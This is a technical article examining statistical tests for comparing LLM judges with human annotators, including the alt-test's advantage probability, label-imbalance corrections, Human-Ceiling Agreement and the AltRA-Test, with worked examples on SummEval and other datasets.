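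The constant judge also scores higher on accuracy. This limits what the average τ of 0.92 on the labelling datasets can show, because two scores with the same flaw can agree closely while both rank a useless judge first. The problem showed up on SummEval because ratings are conventionally evaluated with correlation, which doesn't have this flaw.

On the real data, a judge that gave every summary the same score would have beaten every model on both consistency and fluency. At least two of the three experts gave consistency a 5 on about 89% of the summaries, so always answering 5 would have a ρ of about 0.89 or more, compared with Mistral-v3's 0.87. On fluency, the constant judge would have a ρ of at least 0.86, while the best of the six models had 0.48.

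### Two readings of the same score

In their discussion of SummEval, Calderon and colleagues argue that Mistral-v3's ratings do resemble the experts' on consistency, and that ρ captures this while correlation misses it. Yet they also call it a flaw in their procedure that a constant judge would pass, which is in tension with that argument.

The first argument is right about the overall distribution of ratings, but two raters can both give mostly 5s and still disagree about which summaries deserve less. The experts rated 89% of the summaries 5. If Mistral-v3 had assigned its 5s at random, it would have given a 5 to 97% of those, or 86% of all summaries, and received full credit for nearly all of them. Its actual ρ of 0.87 is barely higher. The same rough calculation gives GPT-4o about 0.30, well below its actual 0.44. Nearly all of Mistral-v3's score on consistency can therefore come from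 how common 5s are, which also fits its correlation of 0.10.

Correlation is the better guide for finding summaries that contain false statements. The experts rated 11% of the summaries below 5 on consistency. Mistral-v3 rated only 3% below 5, so it caught at most about a quarter of the summaries that the experts marked down. GPT-4o rated 66% below 5, which is far too many, but a researcher could check only the 22% that it rated 3 or less. Its correlation with the experts is 0.62, so that group should include many of the summaries they marked down. Correlation is also the better guide for choosing the best of several summaries, because identical ratings of 5 don't show which summary is best.

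The case for ρ is stronger if someone will use the judge's ratings without adjusting them. Mistral-v3's average consistency rating was 4.95, which is closer to the experts' 4.67 than GPT-4o's 3.98 is, so its ratings would give a more accurate report of the average quality of these 1,600 summaries. However, this holds only while most summaries are good. One of the summarisers, Improve-abs, had an average consistency of 3.27. A judge that gave every summary a 5 would overrate it by 1.7 points, and a researcher could assign those ratings without running a model.

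The alt-test gives the worse result here. Mistral-v3 beat all three experts on consistency and the other five models beat none, so the only model that passes is the one that was least able to recognise an inconsistent summary. Calderon and colleagues' recommendation to test each aspect separately is sound, but Mistral-v3 passes here because consistency was tested separately. On the pooled data, all six models had a winning rate of 0.

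### Giving rare labels more weight

To deal with label imbalance, Calderon and colleagues propose inverse probability weighting, which makes an item count for more when its label is rare. With annotator j left out, the label of an item is the majority vote of the remaining annotators. The weight of an item with label y is

w = nⱼ / nⱼ(y)

where nⱼ is the number of items that annotator j labelled and nⱼ(y) is the number of those that have the label y. The weighted advantage probability over annotator j is

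ρⱼ = Σ wᵢWᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where Wᵢ is the usual credit of 1 or 0 for item i. As before, ρ is the average over annotators.

In the example with 100 summaries, each good summary has a weight of 100/90, or about 1.11, and each bad one has a weight of 100/10, or 10. The 90 good summaries and the 10 bad ones therefore have the same total weight, 100 each.

Constant judge: (90 × 1.11 + 10 × 0) / 200 = 0.50

Judge R: (40 × 1.11 + 10 × 10) / 200 = 0.72

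Judge R moves into first place. The alt-test uses the same weights, and the constant judge no longer passes it, because the experts' weighted reverse probability is 1 and the gap of 0.50 exceeds the allowance of 0.2. Judge R still fails too, with a gap of 0.28. Balanced accuracy corrects ordinary accuracy in a similar way.

Calderon and colleagues give the formula but no weighted scores for SummEval, and no later paper appears to have published a SummEval ranking that uses it. Their published label shares allow a guess about Mistral-v3. The experts' majority label for consistency was 1 on about 2% of the summaries, 2 on 7%, 3 on 2% and 5 on 89%. Weighting would give these four groups equal influence. Mistral-v3 almost never answered 1 or 2, so it would lose most of its credit on two of the four groups, and its ρ would probably fall well below 0.87. The published figures don't show where the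 other models would end up.

The correction reduces precision, because a few items can dominate the result. Calderon and colleagues measure this with an effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². In the example it is 36, so the 100 weighted summaries are about as informative as 36 unweighted ones. For the consistency dimension, the published shares imply that 1,600 weighted summaries would be as informative as roughly 220 unweighted ones.

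It could be much worse if a label is extremely rare. The share of summaries with a majority label of 4 rounds to zero but may not be exactly zero. If four summaries had that label, they would carry a fifth of the total weight, and the effective sample size would drop below 80. Merging rare ratings into one group before weighting would avoid this, though someone would have to decide which ratings belong together. Leaving out one of three experts also leaves only two, who have no majority when they disagree, so the tie-breaking rule would affect the weights.

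### Four examples in the prompt

Adding examples to the prompt helped the judges more than any change of measure could. All the results above come from prompts without examples. Calderon and colleagues also tested prompts with four examples on SummEval, as they had on 10K Prompts, again with samples of 100 items. The examples were randomly chosen items with their human majority labels. In each cell, the first figure is without examples and the second is with them.

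| Judge | Consistency: share of 5s | Fluency: share of 5s | Correlation | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 31%, 84% | 1%, 64% | 0.49, 0.60 | 0.53, 0.79 |
| Gemini-Pro | 18%, 74% | 0%, 62% | 0.42, 0.57 | 0.43, 0.77 |
| Gemini-Flash | 39%, 80% | 1%, 68% | 0.47, 0.60 | 0.48, 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 34%, 66% | 3%, 58% | 0.52, 0.58 | 0.49, 0.74 |

Every model's distribution moved most of the way towards the experts', and ρ rose by at least 0.25. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-Pro passed the alt-test, which none of the six models had passed on the pooled data without examples. Asking the models to reason step by step had a smaller and less reliable effect. It raised GPT-4o's ρ to 0.67 but slightly lowered Gemini-Flash's.

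Some of the improvement may come from learning that 5 is the usual answer. If 89% of summaries have a consistency of 5, four random examples will all show a 5 about 63% of the time (0.89⁴), and the prompt won't show what an inconsistent summary looks like. The rise in correlation suggests that the models also became better at ordering the ratings. But this correlation pools the aspects, so it also rises when a judge learns that fluency and consistency usually get higher ratings than coherence, as happened with the features of Lesion. Separate correlations for each aspect would settle the question, but Calderon and colleagues published those only for prompts without examples.

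The experiment also makes the reversal look less like a fixed property of the dataset. For the same 15 judges used on 10K Prompts, the τ-b between correlation and ρ is 0.78. Much of this agreement arises because prompts with examples tended to raise both scores. The 15 judges do not include Llama-3.1 and Mistral-v3, the two models with low correlations and high ρ. The sign of τ on SummEval therefore depends on which judges are compared, and a single judge that gives high scores but discriminates poorly can have a large effect.

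Examples do not help everywhere. Omar and colleagues later tried several kinds of prompt on 201 combinations of judge and dataset, and the judges passed in 35.3% of cases with examples and 37.3% without. On SummEval, the models rarely gave the rating that the experts gave most often, an obvious fault that examples could correct.

### Newer judges on the same summaries

Omar and colleagues also scored 11 judges, most of them newer, on SummEval by the chance-corrected agreement of panels that mixed humans with the judge. All-human panels had an agreement of 0.60. Agreement rose to 0.65 with Gemini-3.1 Pro and fell to 0.28 with Llama-3.1-8B, the worst result of the 11. Llama-3.1 had ranked second of the original six by ρ. The prompts and samples differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that correcting for chance would change the ranking considerably.

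Newer models still have trouble with the fluency scale. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) had two open-weight models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, rate all 1,600 summaries without examples. The experts' median fluency rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries. Gemma 3 matched this median on 13% of the summaries and Qwen 3.5 on 25%, so both did far worse than a judge that always answers 5. Krippendorff's α with the experts was −0.38 for Gemma 3 and −0.19 for Qwen 3.5, which is worse than chance.

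The wording of the task may be part of the reason. Raters following SummEval's definition of fluency are meant to look for formatting problems and capitalisation errors, but its summaries are entirely in lower case. The experts evidently overlooked this, but a model that follows the definition literally has a reason to mark down every summary. This may be why the GPT and Gemini models almost never gave a 5 for fluency when given no examples.

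The two models were better at ordering the summaries than these figures suggest. Haldar and colleagues did not ask for a single answer. They took the probabilities that the model assigned to the ratings 1 to 5, calculated the average rating that these imply and rounded it to a whole number. Two summaries with averages of 2.6 and 3.4 both become a 3, although the model slightly preferred the second. Before rounding, the τ-b between the model's fluency scores and the experts' median ratings was 0.25 for Gemma 3 and 0.30 for Qwen 3.5. (This τ-b compares summaries, not judges.)

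Those values should be judged against a maximum below 1, because the experts' ratings contain many ties. When 86% of the ratings are 5, about three quarters of all pairs of summaries are tied, and unrounded scores that order every other pair correctly would reach a τ-b of only about 0.50. On coherence, where the experts used the whole scale, the limit is about 0.86, and the two models reached 0.43 and 0.42. Relative to these limits, the models ordered the summaries about as well on fluency as on coherence, even though α was strongly positive on coherence (0.52 and 0.56) and negative on fluency.

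Haldar and colleagues also tried correcting the scale with human ratings. They used 1,280 of the summaries to learn a mapping from unrounded scores to expert ratings that preserved the order of the scores, then tested it on the other 320. On fluency, α rose from −0.42 to 0.29 for Gemma 3 and from −0.11 to 0.29 for Qwen 3.5. A single expert's α with the median of the other two averaged 0.57, so the corrected judges still agreed with the experts much less than a single expert did.

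The same correction lowered α in five of the six comparisons on the other aspects, where the models had already used the scale reasonably well. For Qwen 3.5 on relevance, α fell from 0.52 to 0.30. A researcher should therefore compare the judge's ratings with human ratings on each aspect before rescaling them, and check the result on summaries that weren't used to make the correction.

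## Noisy annotators and contested items

SummEval's experts agreed closely, partly because they had revised their ratings after seeing one another's scores. On many datasets people agree far less, and their noise affects every judge's ρ. Researchers can rarely tell how much of the disagreement in real data is error, because nobody knows the right labels. Calderon and colleagues therefore also simulated annotators whose reliability they could set.

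### Simulated annotators

Each simulated dataset has 500 items and a fixed number of categories, whose frequencies are random. The simulation draws a gold label (the right answer) for each item according to those frequencies. A rater with noise level η gives the gold label with probability 1 − η. Otherwise, the rater draws a random label using the same frequencies, and this label can still be correct by chance. The judge labels items the same way, with its own noise level.

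Each dataset has six annotators. The simulation repeatedly picks three of them and between 30 and 200 items, then runs the alt-test on that sample. Every published result averages 2,500 samples, 50 from each of 50 datasets. In this set-up, Cohen's kappa between two annotators is (1 − η)², where η is the noise level, so a noise level of 0.1 means strong agreement (0.81) and 0.5 means weak agreement (0.25).

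With four categories, a judge exactly as noisy as the annotators passed the test with fewer than 50 items when ε was 0.2, but did not pass when ε was below 0.1. A judge whose noise level was more than 0.3 below the annotators' could pass even when ε was 0. For a given difference in noise between the judge and the annotators, the test needed more items when both were noisier.

An LLM judge passes more easily when the human annotators are unreliable, so a researcher who wants a model to pass could recruit bad annotators. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this and say that researchers should always report how well their annotators agree.

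### Why more categories can make passing easier

With the judge's noise level at 0.2, more categories made it harder for the judge to pass when the annotators were reliable (a kappa of at least 0.6) and easier when they were unreliable (0.4 or less). Calderon and colleagues attribute the easier passes to ties. When unreliable annotators choose among many labels, the judge and the left-out annotator often each give a label that neither of the other two annotators gave, and the judge gets credit for the tie. The judge's accuracy against the majority vote falls at the same time.

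A direct calculation supports part of this explanation. The table assumes that the labels are equally common and that the noise level is 0.5 for the annotators and 0.2 for the judge.

| Outcome of a comparison | 2 labels | 10 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and left-out annotator both match nobody | 6% | 23% |
| They tie by matching equally many people | 76% | 39% |
| Judge fits better | 13% | 28% |
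| Annotator fits better | 6% | 10% |

Ties in which both are wrong become much more common, but ties overall become rarer. The judge passes more easily mainly because it wins more comparisons outright. A random draw is right half the time with two labels but only one time in ten with ten. More categories therefore hurt whichever side draws at random more often, which is the judge unless the annotators are careless.

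In this example, the judge's ρ falls only from 0.94 to 0.90, while its accuracy drops from 0.78 to 0.56. Someone who saw only ρ would not notice that the majority vote had become a much worse guide to the right answer.

Calderon and colleagues consider it appropriate for a judge to pass in such cases, because it is more reliable than the human annotators. That is true in the simulation, where every item has one right answer. On a real task with many labels, such as the word associations in WAX, annotators may disagree because several labels are defensible, and then a pass is weaker evidence that the judge is better.

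For noisy annotators, "The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge" recommends setting ε to at most 0.1, using more items, and reporting accuracy and human agreement alongside the test. Accuracy and human agreement also help when ranking judges by average advantage probability (ρ), because they show whether a high ρ comes from a good judge or a noisy panel.

### Three judges and two panels

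Suppose a task has ten equally common labels, and three judges give the right one 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. There are two panels of three annotators, a careful one whose members are each right 90% of the time and an unreliable one whose members are each right half the time. Judges and annotators all err independently, and all wrong labels are equally likely. The lead in the table is ρ minus the reverse probability, so a positive lead favours the judge.

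| Panel | Judge is right | ρ | Accuracy against majority vote | Lead over annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Careful | 80% | 0.82 | 0.78 | −0.10 |
| Careful | 70% | 0.74 | 0.69 | −0.19 |
| Unreliable | 90% | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Unreliable | 80% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Unreliable | 70% | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.13 |

The same three judges appear in both halves of the table, but each has a higher ρ with the unreliable panel. The gap in ρ between the best and worst judge shrinks from 0.17 to 0.07. Accuracy falls for all three, and its range shrinks from 0.20 to 0.11. Both scores still rank the judges correctly, but the order would be less certain on a real sample. With the unreliable panel, it takes about twice as many items to separate the best judge from the second best by ρ.

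The narrowing of the gap between the best and worst judges is more dependable than the rise in ρ. With four labels instead of ten, unreliable people would agree on the same wrong label more often, so the best judge's ρ would drop slightly, from 0.92 to 0.90. The gap would still shrink by more than half.

### Why ρ values from different datasets are not comparable

In the table, the judge that is right 70% of the time has a ρ of 0.86 with the unreliable panel, while the judge that is right 80% of the time has a ρ of only 0.82 with the careful panel. Comparing ρ across the two panels would favour the worse judge. The 70% judge is also much better than the annotators on its panel, while the 80% judge is worse than those on its panel.

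Real results show similar mismatches. Gemini-Pro on WAX and GPT-4o-mini on MT-Bench both have a ρ of 0.74, but their accuracies are 0.39 and 0.60. Gemini-Pro beat half of WAX's eight crowd workers in the alt-test, whereas GPT-4o-mini beat none of MT-Bench's three experts, even with a larger allowance. (WAX had about twice as many items per annotator, which helped Gemini-Pro.)

Ties made the earlier comparison between KiloGram and CEBaB-A misleading. Annotator reliability is a separate reason for caution, because ρ, the probability that a judge does at least as well as a random annotator, depends on who the annotators are. The lead over annotators is easier to interpret than ρ because zero always means that wins and losses balance. But it also depends on the annotators, so it cannot show that a judge is better at one task than at another.

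Averaging ρ over several datasets to choose one judge is less of a problem if every judge labelled every dataset. Datasets with reliable annotators will usually influence the result more, because the judges' scores are further apart on them.

### Judges that seem to beat people on contested items

Noise can also mislead researchers who look separately at the items that people find hard. He et al. studied this on three software-engineering benchmarks: 1,163 code summaries with three ratings each, 400 commit messages with six ratings each, and 124 pieces of Java code that nine students rated for readability. They sorted the items into three groups by how closely the raters agreed. For example, the lowest-agreement group of code summaries contains those to which all three raters gave different scores.

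They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α. For a human baseline, they compared each rater's scores with the median of the other raters' scores. They compared each judge's scores with the median of the whole panel. The judges were the models that had done best in the original studies: GPT-4-turbo on code summaries, GPT-4 on commit messages and Mistral Large on readability.

| Criterion | All items: judge | All items: held-out human | Lowest-agreement group: judge | Lowest-agreement group: held-out human |
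|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary content, Java | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Summary content, Python | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.41 | −0.02 |
| Commit message: what changed | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Commit message: why it changed | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Readability | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 | −0.40 |

People are ahead of the judge in every row when all items are included, although the difference on readability is not statistically significant. In the lowest-agreement group, the judge is ahead in four of the five rows. That group has only nine readability items, too few to support any conclusion, but GPT-4-turbo's lead of 0.43 on the content of code summaries is large and significant in both languages.

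He and colleagues then put a human in the judge's place by holding out one of the three raters. They used the other two to decide which summaries were contested and calculated the same lead for the held-out rater, which was 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead under the same conditions was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30. So the original lead does not show that the model judged contested summaries better than people do.

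The bias arises because the same ratings determine both which items are contested and how well people do on them. For example, Ann, Ben and Carla might each answer 80% of a set of yes/no questions correctly, with independent errors. On the questions where Ann and Ben disagree, exactly one of them is right, so their average accuracy is 50%. Carla's answers don't affect which questions are selected, so she is still right on 80% of them and looks far better than Ann and Ben, although all three are equally good.

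On the question of why a commit was made, most of GPT-4's apparent advantage over the human raters came from comparing it with their median. In the lowest-agreement group, GPT-4's α with the panel's median was 0.63, while the raters' α with one another was 0.40. A median averages out some individual noise, so it is easier to agree with than another person's score. A held-out human compared with a median reached 0.57, and the remaining difference from GPT-4 was not significant. When three raters selected the items and the other three evaluated them, GPT-4's lead was only 0.03.

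### Whether the same bias affects ρ

ρ avoids the problem with the baseline, because the judge and the left-out annotator face exactly the same remaining people. It also avoids the selection problem as long as it covers all the items. Suppose a judge and three annotators each answer yes/no questions correctly 80% of the time, independently of one another. The annotators will be unanimous on 52% of the questions and split on 48%.

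| Items | ρ | Reverse probability | Lead over annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 0.79 | 1.00 | −0.21 |
| Contested | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| All | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

Although the judge is just as good as people, it seems clearly worse than them on the unanimous items and clearly better on the contested ones. These two biases cancel exactly over all the items, so the comparison is fair on the full dataset but not on either part alone.

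The way researchers collect labels can still introduce selection. Some projects ask a third person for a label only when the first two disagree. If a researcher then calculates ρ only on items with three labels, every item is contested, and every judge will score exactly 1 on a yes/no task. Sampling items at random before anyone labels them, as Calderon and colleagues assume, prevents this.

### Human-Ceiling Agreement

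He and colleagues propose a different single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), which gives contested items less weight. It compares three distances on each item:

- H is the average distance between two people's ratings.
- D is the average distance between the judge's rating and each person's.
- R is the average distance between people's ratings and a random rating, drawn according to how often people used each rating in the whole dataset.

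The weight of an item is w = R − H, or zero if that is negative. An item therefore counts only if people are closer to one another than a random rating is to them. The score is

HCA = Σ w(R − D) / Σ w(R − H)

with both sums running over all items. A judge no better than random ratings gets about 0, and one as close to people as they are to each other gets 1.

On summary 6 of the example with Judges X and Y, the annotators answered 2, 1 and 2. H is 0.67 and R is 1.85, so the weight is 1.19. Judge X answered 4, and its distance from the annotators (D = 2.33) is greater than a random rating's would be on average. Judge Y answered 1 and was as close to the annotators as they were to each other (D = 0.67). Over all six summaries, HCA is 0.42 for Judge X and 0.57 for Judge Y. ρ gives the opposite ranking, with 0.72 for Judge X and 0.61 for Judge Y. It depends only on who is closer, so Judge X's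 large error on summary 6 lowered its ρ no more than a small one could have.

Summary 6 also has a greater weight than summary 2 (0.89), on which all three annotators answered 4, because low ratings are rare in this dataset and random ratings are usually far from them. This weighting helps with label imbalance. In the example from the SummEval discussion, where 90 of 100 summaries deserved a 5 and the rest a 2, the judge that always answered 5 had a ρ of 0.90 and Judge R had 0.50. Under HCA, the judge that always answered 5 scores 0 and Judge R scores 0.81.

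ρ and HCA also treat strong disagreement differently. Suppose three people rate an item 1, 3 and 5 on a scale whose five ratings are equally common. H is 2.67 and R is 1.73, so the item has no weight and adds nothing to either sum in HCA. Under ρ it counts as much as any other item, so contested items like this can raise or lower a judge's score. Any whole-number rating earns the judge at least two thirds of the credit for this item.

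Dropping contested items doesn't always change the ranking. With yes/no labels coded as 0 and 1 and three annotators per item, every split item has zero weight in HCA. If both labels are equally common, HCA is 1 minus twice the share of unanimous items that the judge gets wrong. Because ρ depends on the same share, the two always rank judges in the same order. Accuracy and ρ rank Judges P and Q in opposite orders, and HCA agrees with ρ, giving them 0.80 and 0.93. HCA therefore doesn't help a researcher who believes that majorities on contested items are usually right and wants to reward judges for agreeing with them.

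He and colleagues also calculated HCA for newer models and for two systems that combine several model ratings. For explaining why a commit was made, α and HCA rank the six judges scored by both in almost the same order, with GPT-4 first. For describing what changed, GPT-4 rises from fifth by α to third by HCA, overtaking Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The confidence intervals of these three judges overlap widely, so the change may be noise.

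On readability, several judges scored above 1, including Claude 3 Sonnet (1.01) and the multi-agent system CodeVisionary (1.13). The students' ratings were barely closer to one another than to random ratings, so the HCA scale is very short. He et al. warn that a score above 1 does not show that a judge rates better than a human, and they recommend reporting HCA alongside the results for each agreement group.

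### When a rater could defend more than one label

Both HCA and ρ start from one label per person, which hides any doubt the person had. A rater may think a comment is toxic on one reading and harmless on another, but still has to choose. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this a forced choice in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They instead ask each rater for a response set, meaning every label the rater considers reasonable.

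Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected using the usual measures based on forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. Performance was measured by how well a judge's ratings served a later task, such as deciding which comments to remove. The comparison did not include ρ.

The difficulty arises when people and models resolve doubt differently. If people who are unsure usually answer "not toxic" and a judge usually answers "toxic", they will disagree even when both see the same two readings. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot determine the response sets unless the instructions give every combination of reasonable answers its own option. For a yes/no question, adding "maybe" for cases where both answers are reasonable would be enough.

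Their toxicity example also shows how much the choice of judge can depend on an assumption. The dataset contained only forced choices, so they had to assume how many people who did not choose "toxic" would still have accepted it as reasonable. In an earlier version of the paper, which compared five judges, ranking by accuracy put Claude Sonnet 3.5 first whatever the assumption. If none of those people would have accepted "toxic", Claude's ratings led to the same moderation decisions as people's on 61% of comments, against 6% for Mistral Small. If 40% would have accepted it, the figures were 42% and 100%, so response sets from real raters would be needed to show which model was the better choice.

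In simulations, a 30% error rate among human raters affected the choice of judge less than differences in how people and models answered when in doubt. Random rater errors affect every judge's score, as in the example with two panels, but often leave the ranking unchanged. A particular judge's habit of answering "toxic" when in doubt can move that judge up or down the ranking.

ρ can credit an alternative reading only if another annotator chose it. If all three annotators see both readings and all settle on "not toxic", they look unanimous, and a judge that answers "toxic" gets no credit for an answer that each of them would have accepted.

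## Datasets in which each item has different annotators

The simulated panels of noisy annotators had the same members for every item. In many real projects, crowd workers label a handful of items and leave, and the published dataset doesn't record who gave which label. Omar and colleagues assembled 20 datasets for their AltRA-Test, and the same people labelled every evaluated item in only four of them. Different people labelled different items in nine, and the other seven don't identify the annotators. One of the nine, a hate-speech dataset, has 7,912 annotators who labelled about six of the evaluated items each.

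### What ρ needs to know about the annotators

A single comparison between the judge and a left-out annotator uses only the labels on one item, so it doesn't matter which annotators gave them. The next step requires annotator identities because ρ averages over each annotator's items before averaging over annotators.

If a dataset doesn't identify its annotators, a researcher can leave out each label on each item in turn and average all the comparisons together. This pooled average equals ρ if every annotator labelled the same number of items. Otherwise the two can differ a lot, because ρ weights annotators equally, whether they labelled ten items or a thousand.

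Suppose two judges do equally well against all but two annotators, one with 1,000 items and one with ten.

| | Judge M | Judge N |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage probability over the annotator with 1,000 items | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Advantage probability over the annotator with 10 items | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Average over the two annotators | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Average over the 1,010 comparisons | 0.90 | 0.80 |

ρ puts Judge N first. Its lead comes from two comparisons with the second annotator, which outweigh 100 comparisons with the first.

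Equal weights make sense if the annotators are a sample from a larger group and the researcher wants to compare the judge with a typical member. They also stop one prolific annotator from deciding the result. But they count the noisiest estimates as much as the most reliable ones. An advantage probability of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.13 when estimated from ten items and about 0.01 when estimated from a thousand.

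The usual remedy is to drop people with few items, which can be expensive. On MT-Bench, it left only three of 58 people. Omar and colleagues required at least 30 items per person when they ran the alt-test on their own collection, and only nine of the 20 datasets qualified. (They describe the alt-test as needing the same annotators on every item, which is stricter than its actual use. On WAX, the average item had labels from fewer than six of the eight annotators.)

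### 288 people with ten comparisons each

*STATe-of-Thoughts* presents a method for generating text through explicit rhetorical choices. It used language models to judge which of two arguments was more persuasive, and compared the judgments of one model, GPT-5-mini, with those of 288 people. Each person judged ten pairs of arguments for banning single-use plastics, from a pool of 50, so each pair had about 58 human votes. GPT-5-mini had a ρ of 0.841 and agreed with the majority on 72% of the pairs.

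The study reported ρ as its alt-test result, and the winning rate would have been almost useless here. With ten items per participant, the smallest p-value a signed-rank test can produce is 1/1,024, or about 0.001, and only if the judge does at least as well as the participant on all ten. The correction for 288 related tests sets limits that rise from 0.00003 for the smallest p-value to 0.008 for the largest, and one loss in ten would usually put a p-value above its limit. If losses were spread at random, a judge with a ρ of 0.84 would avoid any loss against only about 18% of the participants (0.841¹⁰), but it needs half to pass. Even a ρ of 0.93 would probably not be enough.

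ρ avoids this problem because it averages 2,880 comparisons. Everybody compared ten pairs, so the weighting of annotators makes no difference either.

However, the 0.841 is less impressive when compared with what a random person or a coin toss would score. Two participants gave the same answer only 56% of the time. If one of them took the judge's place, they would differ from the left-out person 44% of the time and give the less popular answer in about half of those cases. A randomly chosen person would therefore have a ρ of about 0.78. The 56% agreement also implies that people sided with the majority between 56% and 67% of the time, so a judge that tossed a coin would have a ρ of 0.66 to 0.72.

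GPT-5-mini thus predicted the majority better than a typical participant, by 5 to 16 percentage points. This lead is uncertain, because the number of argument pairs limits the precision more than the number of people does. Agreement of 72% on 50 pairs has a standard error of about 6 points. Spreading the same 2,880 answers over more pairs, with fewer votes each, would have given a more precise estimate.

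Choosing ρ over the winning rate was right, but ρ is meant for comparing judges, and the human study tested only GPT-5-mini. To decide whether GPT-5-mini could replace human annotators, the study also needed the reverse probability and an interval from resampling the 50 pairs. The paper used two other models to judge arguments elsewhere, and calculating their ρ on the same votes would have shown whether GPT-5-mini was the best of the three.

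### Replacing labels instead of people

AltRA-Test never uses the annotators' names. It needs at least three human labels per item and works as follows:

1. Draw as many items as the dataset has, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each item drawn, pick k of its human labels at random, usually three.
3. Replace one of the k labels, again at random, with the judge's.
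4. Calculate the agreement of the all-human panels, Rₕ, and of the mixed panels, Rₘ. Omar and colleagues use Krippendorff's α for both.
5. Add a margin to the difference Rₘ − Rₕ.

After repeating this 300 times, the test passes the judge if the fifth percentile of the adjusted differences is above zero. The margin is

ε = c × (3 / k) × (1 − Rₕ)

with c set at 0.1. It allows the judge to increase the annotators' disagreement by a tenth when panels have three members. If people have an α of 0.90, the mixed panels may lose only 0.01, but if people have an α of 0.40, they may lose 0.06. The factor 3/k shrinks the margin for larger panels, in which a single label matters less. In the alt-test, ε depends on whether the annotators are experts or crowd workers, so this margin removes one decision that could change the result.

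Omar and colleagues propose ranking judges by the average of Rₘ over all draws, without the margin. This score weights people differently from ρ because every item is equally likely to be drawn, and so is every label on a given item. A person who labelled 1,000 items therefore influences the result about a hundred times as much as one who labelled ten.

### How well the new test works

The simulations resemble those Calderon and colleagues ran for the alt-test. The judges were sometimes less noisy than the annotators and sometimes noisier. A good test should pass the less noisy judges and fail the noisier ones.

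Omar and colleagues varied the allowance in each test and compared results at settings where fewer than 5% of the worse judges passed. When both tests passed the same share of worse judges, AltRA-Test passed more of the better judges than the alt-test did, and its advantage was largest with few items. With c at 0.1 and 200 items, AltRA-Test passed 98% of the better judges and 1% of the worse ones. With 100 items, it passed 88% of the better judges. On tasks with equally common labels or ordered ratings, both tests could pass every better judge while passing fewer than 5% of the worse ones.

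The two tests differed more when the annotators tended to make the same mistake on an item and the judge did not. The alt-test (with an ε of 0.1) then passed 18% of the worse judges, while AltRA-Test passed 2%. Both passed about 90% of the better ones.

Spreading the labels over more people had almost no effect on AltRA-Test, which is the strongest reason to use it on sparse data. Even when every annotator labelled only one item, it passed at least 98% of the better judges and at most 2% of the worse ones.

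The real experiments covered 18 judges and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Some models don't accept every kind of input, so there were 201 combinations of judge and dataset. With prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning, judges passed in 71 of them (35%). Choosing the best of up to five kinds of prompt for each judge raised this to 95 (47%), though it also gave each judge more chances to pass by luck. Passing depended more on the dataset than on the judge. Every model passed on restaurant reviews from CEBaB, and none passed on four other datasets, including one where people rated how lonely the writer of a text was and their ratings had an α of 0.90.

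Only one dataset, CIFAR-10H, had known answers to check the decisions against. It contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cats and trucks, and the average annotator was right on 94% of them. Nine of the 45 combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate. Eight of those nine passed, and none of the other 36 did. This is good evidence that the pass-or-fail decision works on an easy task with clear answers, but Omar and colleagues did not check whether mixed-panel agreement also put the models in order of accuracy.

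The test is unreliable when people barely agree. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random passed 62% to 92% of the time when human α was below 0.05, but never when α was above 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend an α of at least 0.2. Five of their own datasets fall below this, as do the votes on persuasive arguments in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (α = 0.118).

Pooling all annotators' labels can also hide disagreement between groups. On DICES-350, where 123 people rated the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed with panels drawn from all the annotators. When each panel came from a single demographic group, only Gemma-3-12B passed in all 13 groups. The other three narrowly failed among Latinx annotators.

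### Mixed-panel agreement and ρ on the same items

The invented judges P and Q, which accuracy and ρ ranked in opposite orders, show how the new score differs from ρ. Judge P contradicted six of the 60 unanimous panels, and Judge Q contradicted two. But on the 40 split items, Judge P always sided with the majority, while Judge Q did so half the time.

If the judge uses each label as often as the annotators do, Omar and colleagues show that replacing one of k labels changes agreement by

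Rₘ − Rₕ = 2(D_H − D_J) / (k × D_E)

where D_H is how often two annotators disagree on an item, D_J how often the judge and an annotator disagree, and D_E how often two labels would differ by chance. Suppose that yes and no are equally common, so D_E is 0.5. On each split item, two of the three pairs of annotators disagree, so D_H is 0.4 × 2/3, or 0.267, and Rₕ is 0.47.

| | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
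| Disagreement with individual annotators (D_J) | 0.193 | 0.220 |
| Change in agreement | +0.10 | +0.06 |
| Mixed-panel agreement | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| ρ | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Judge P ranks first by mixed-panel agreement, as it did by accuracy, but Judge Q ranks first by ρ. Unlike ρ, mixed-panel agreement reflects whether a judge agrees with the two people in the majority or the one dissenter on a split item.

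Correcting for chance did not change the order here, because both judges used the labels equally often. The correction matters more on data like SummEval's. In the earlier example with 90 good summaries and ten bad ones, the constant judge always answered 5, while Judge R found the bad summaries but often gave good ones a 4. The table shows their mixed-panel agreement for three ways of measuring the distance between ratings.

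| | Constant judge | Judge R |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Mixed-panel agreement, every mismatch equal | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mixed-panel agreement, distance for ordered categories | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Mixed-panel agreement, squared distance | 0.46 | 0.80 |

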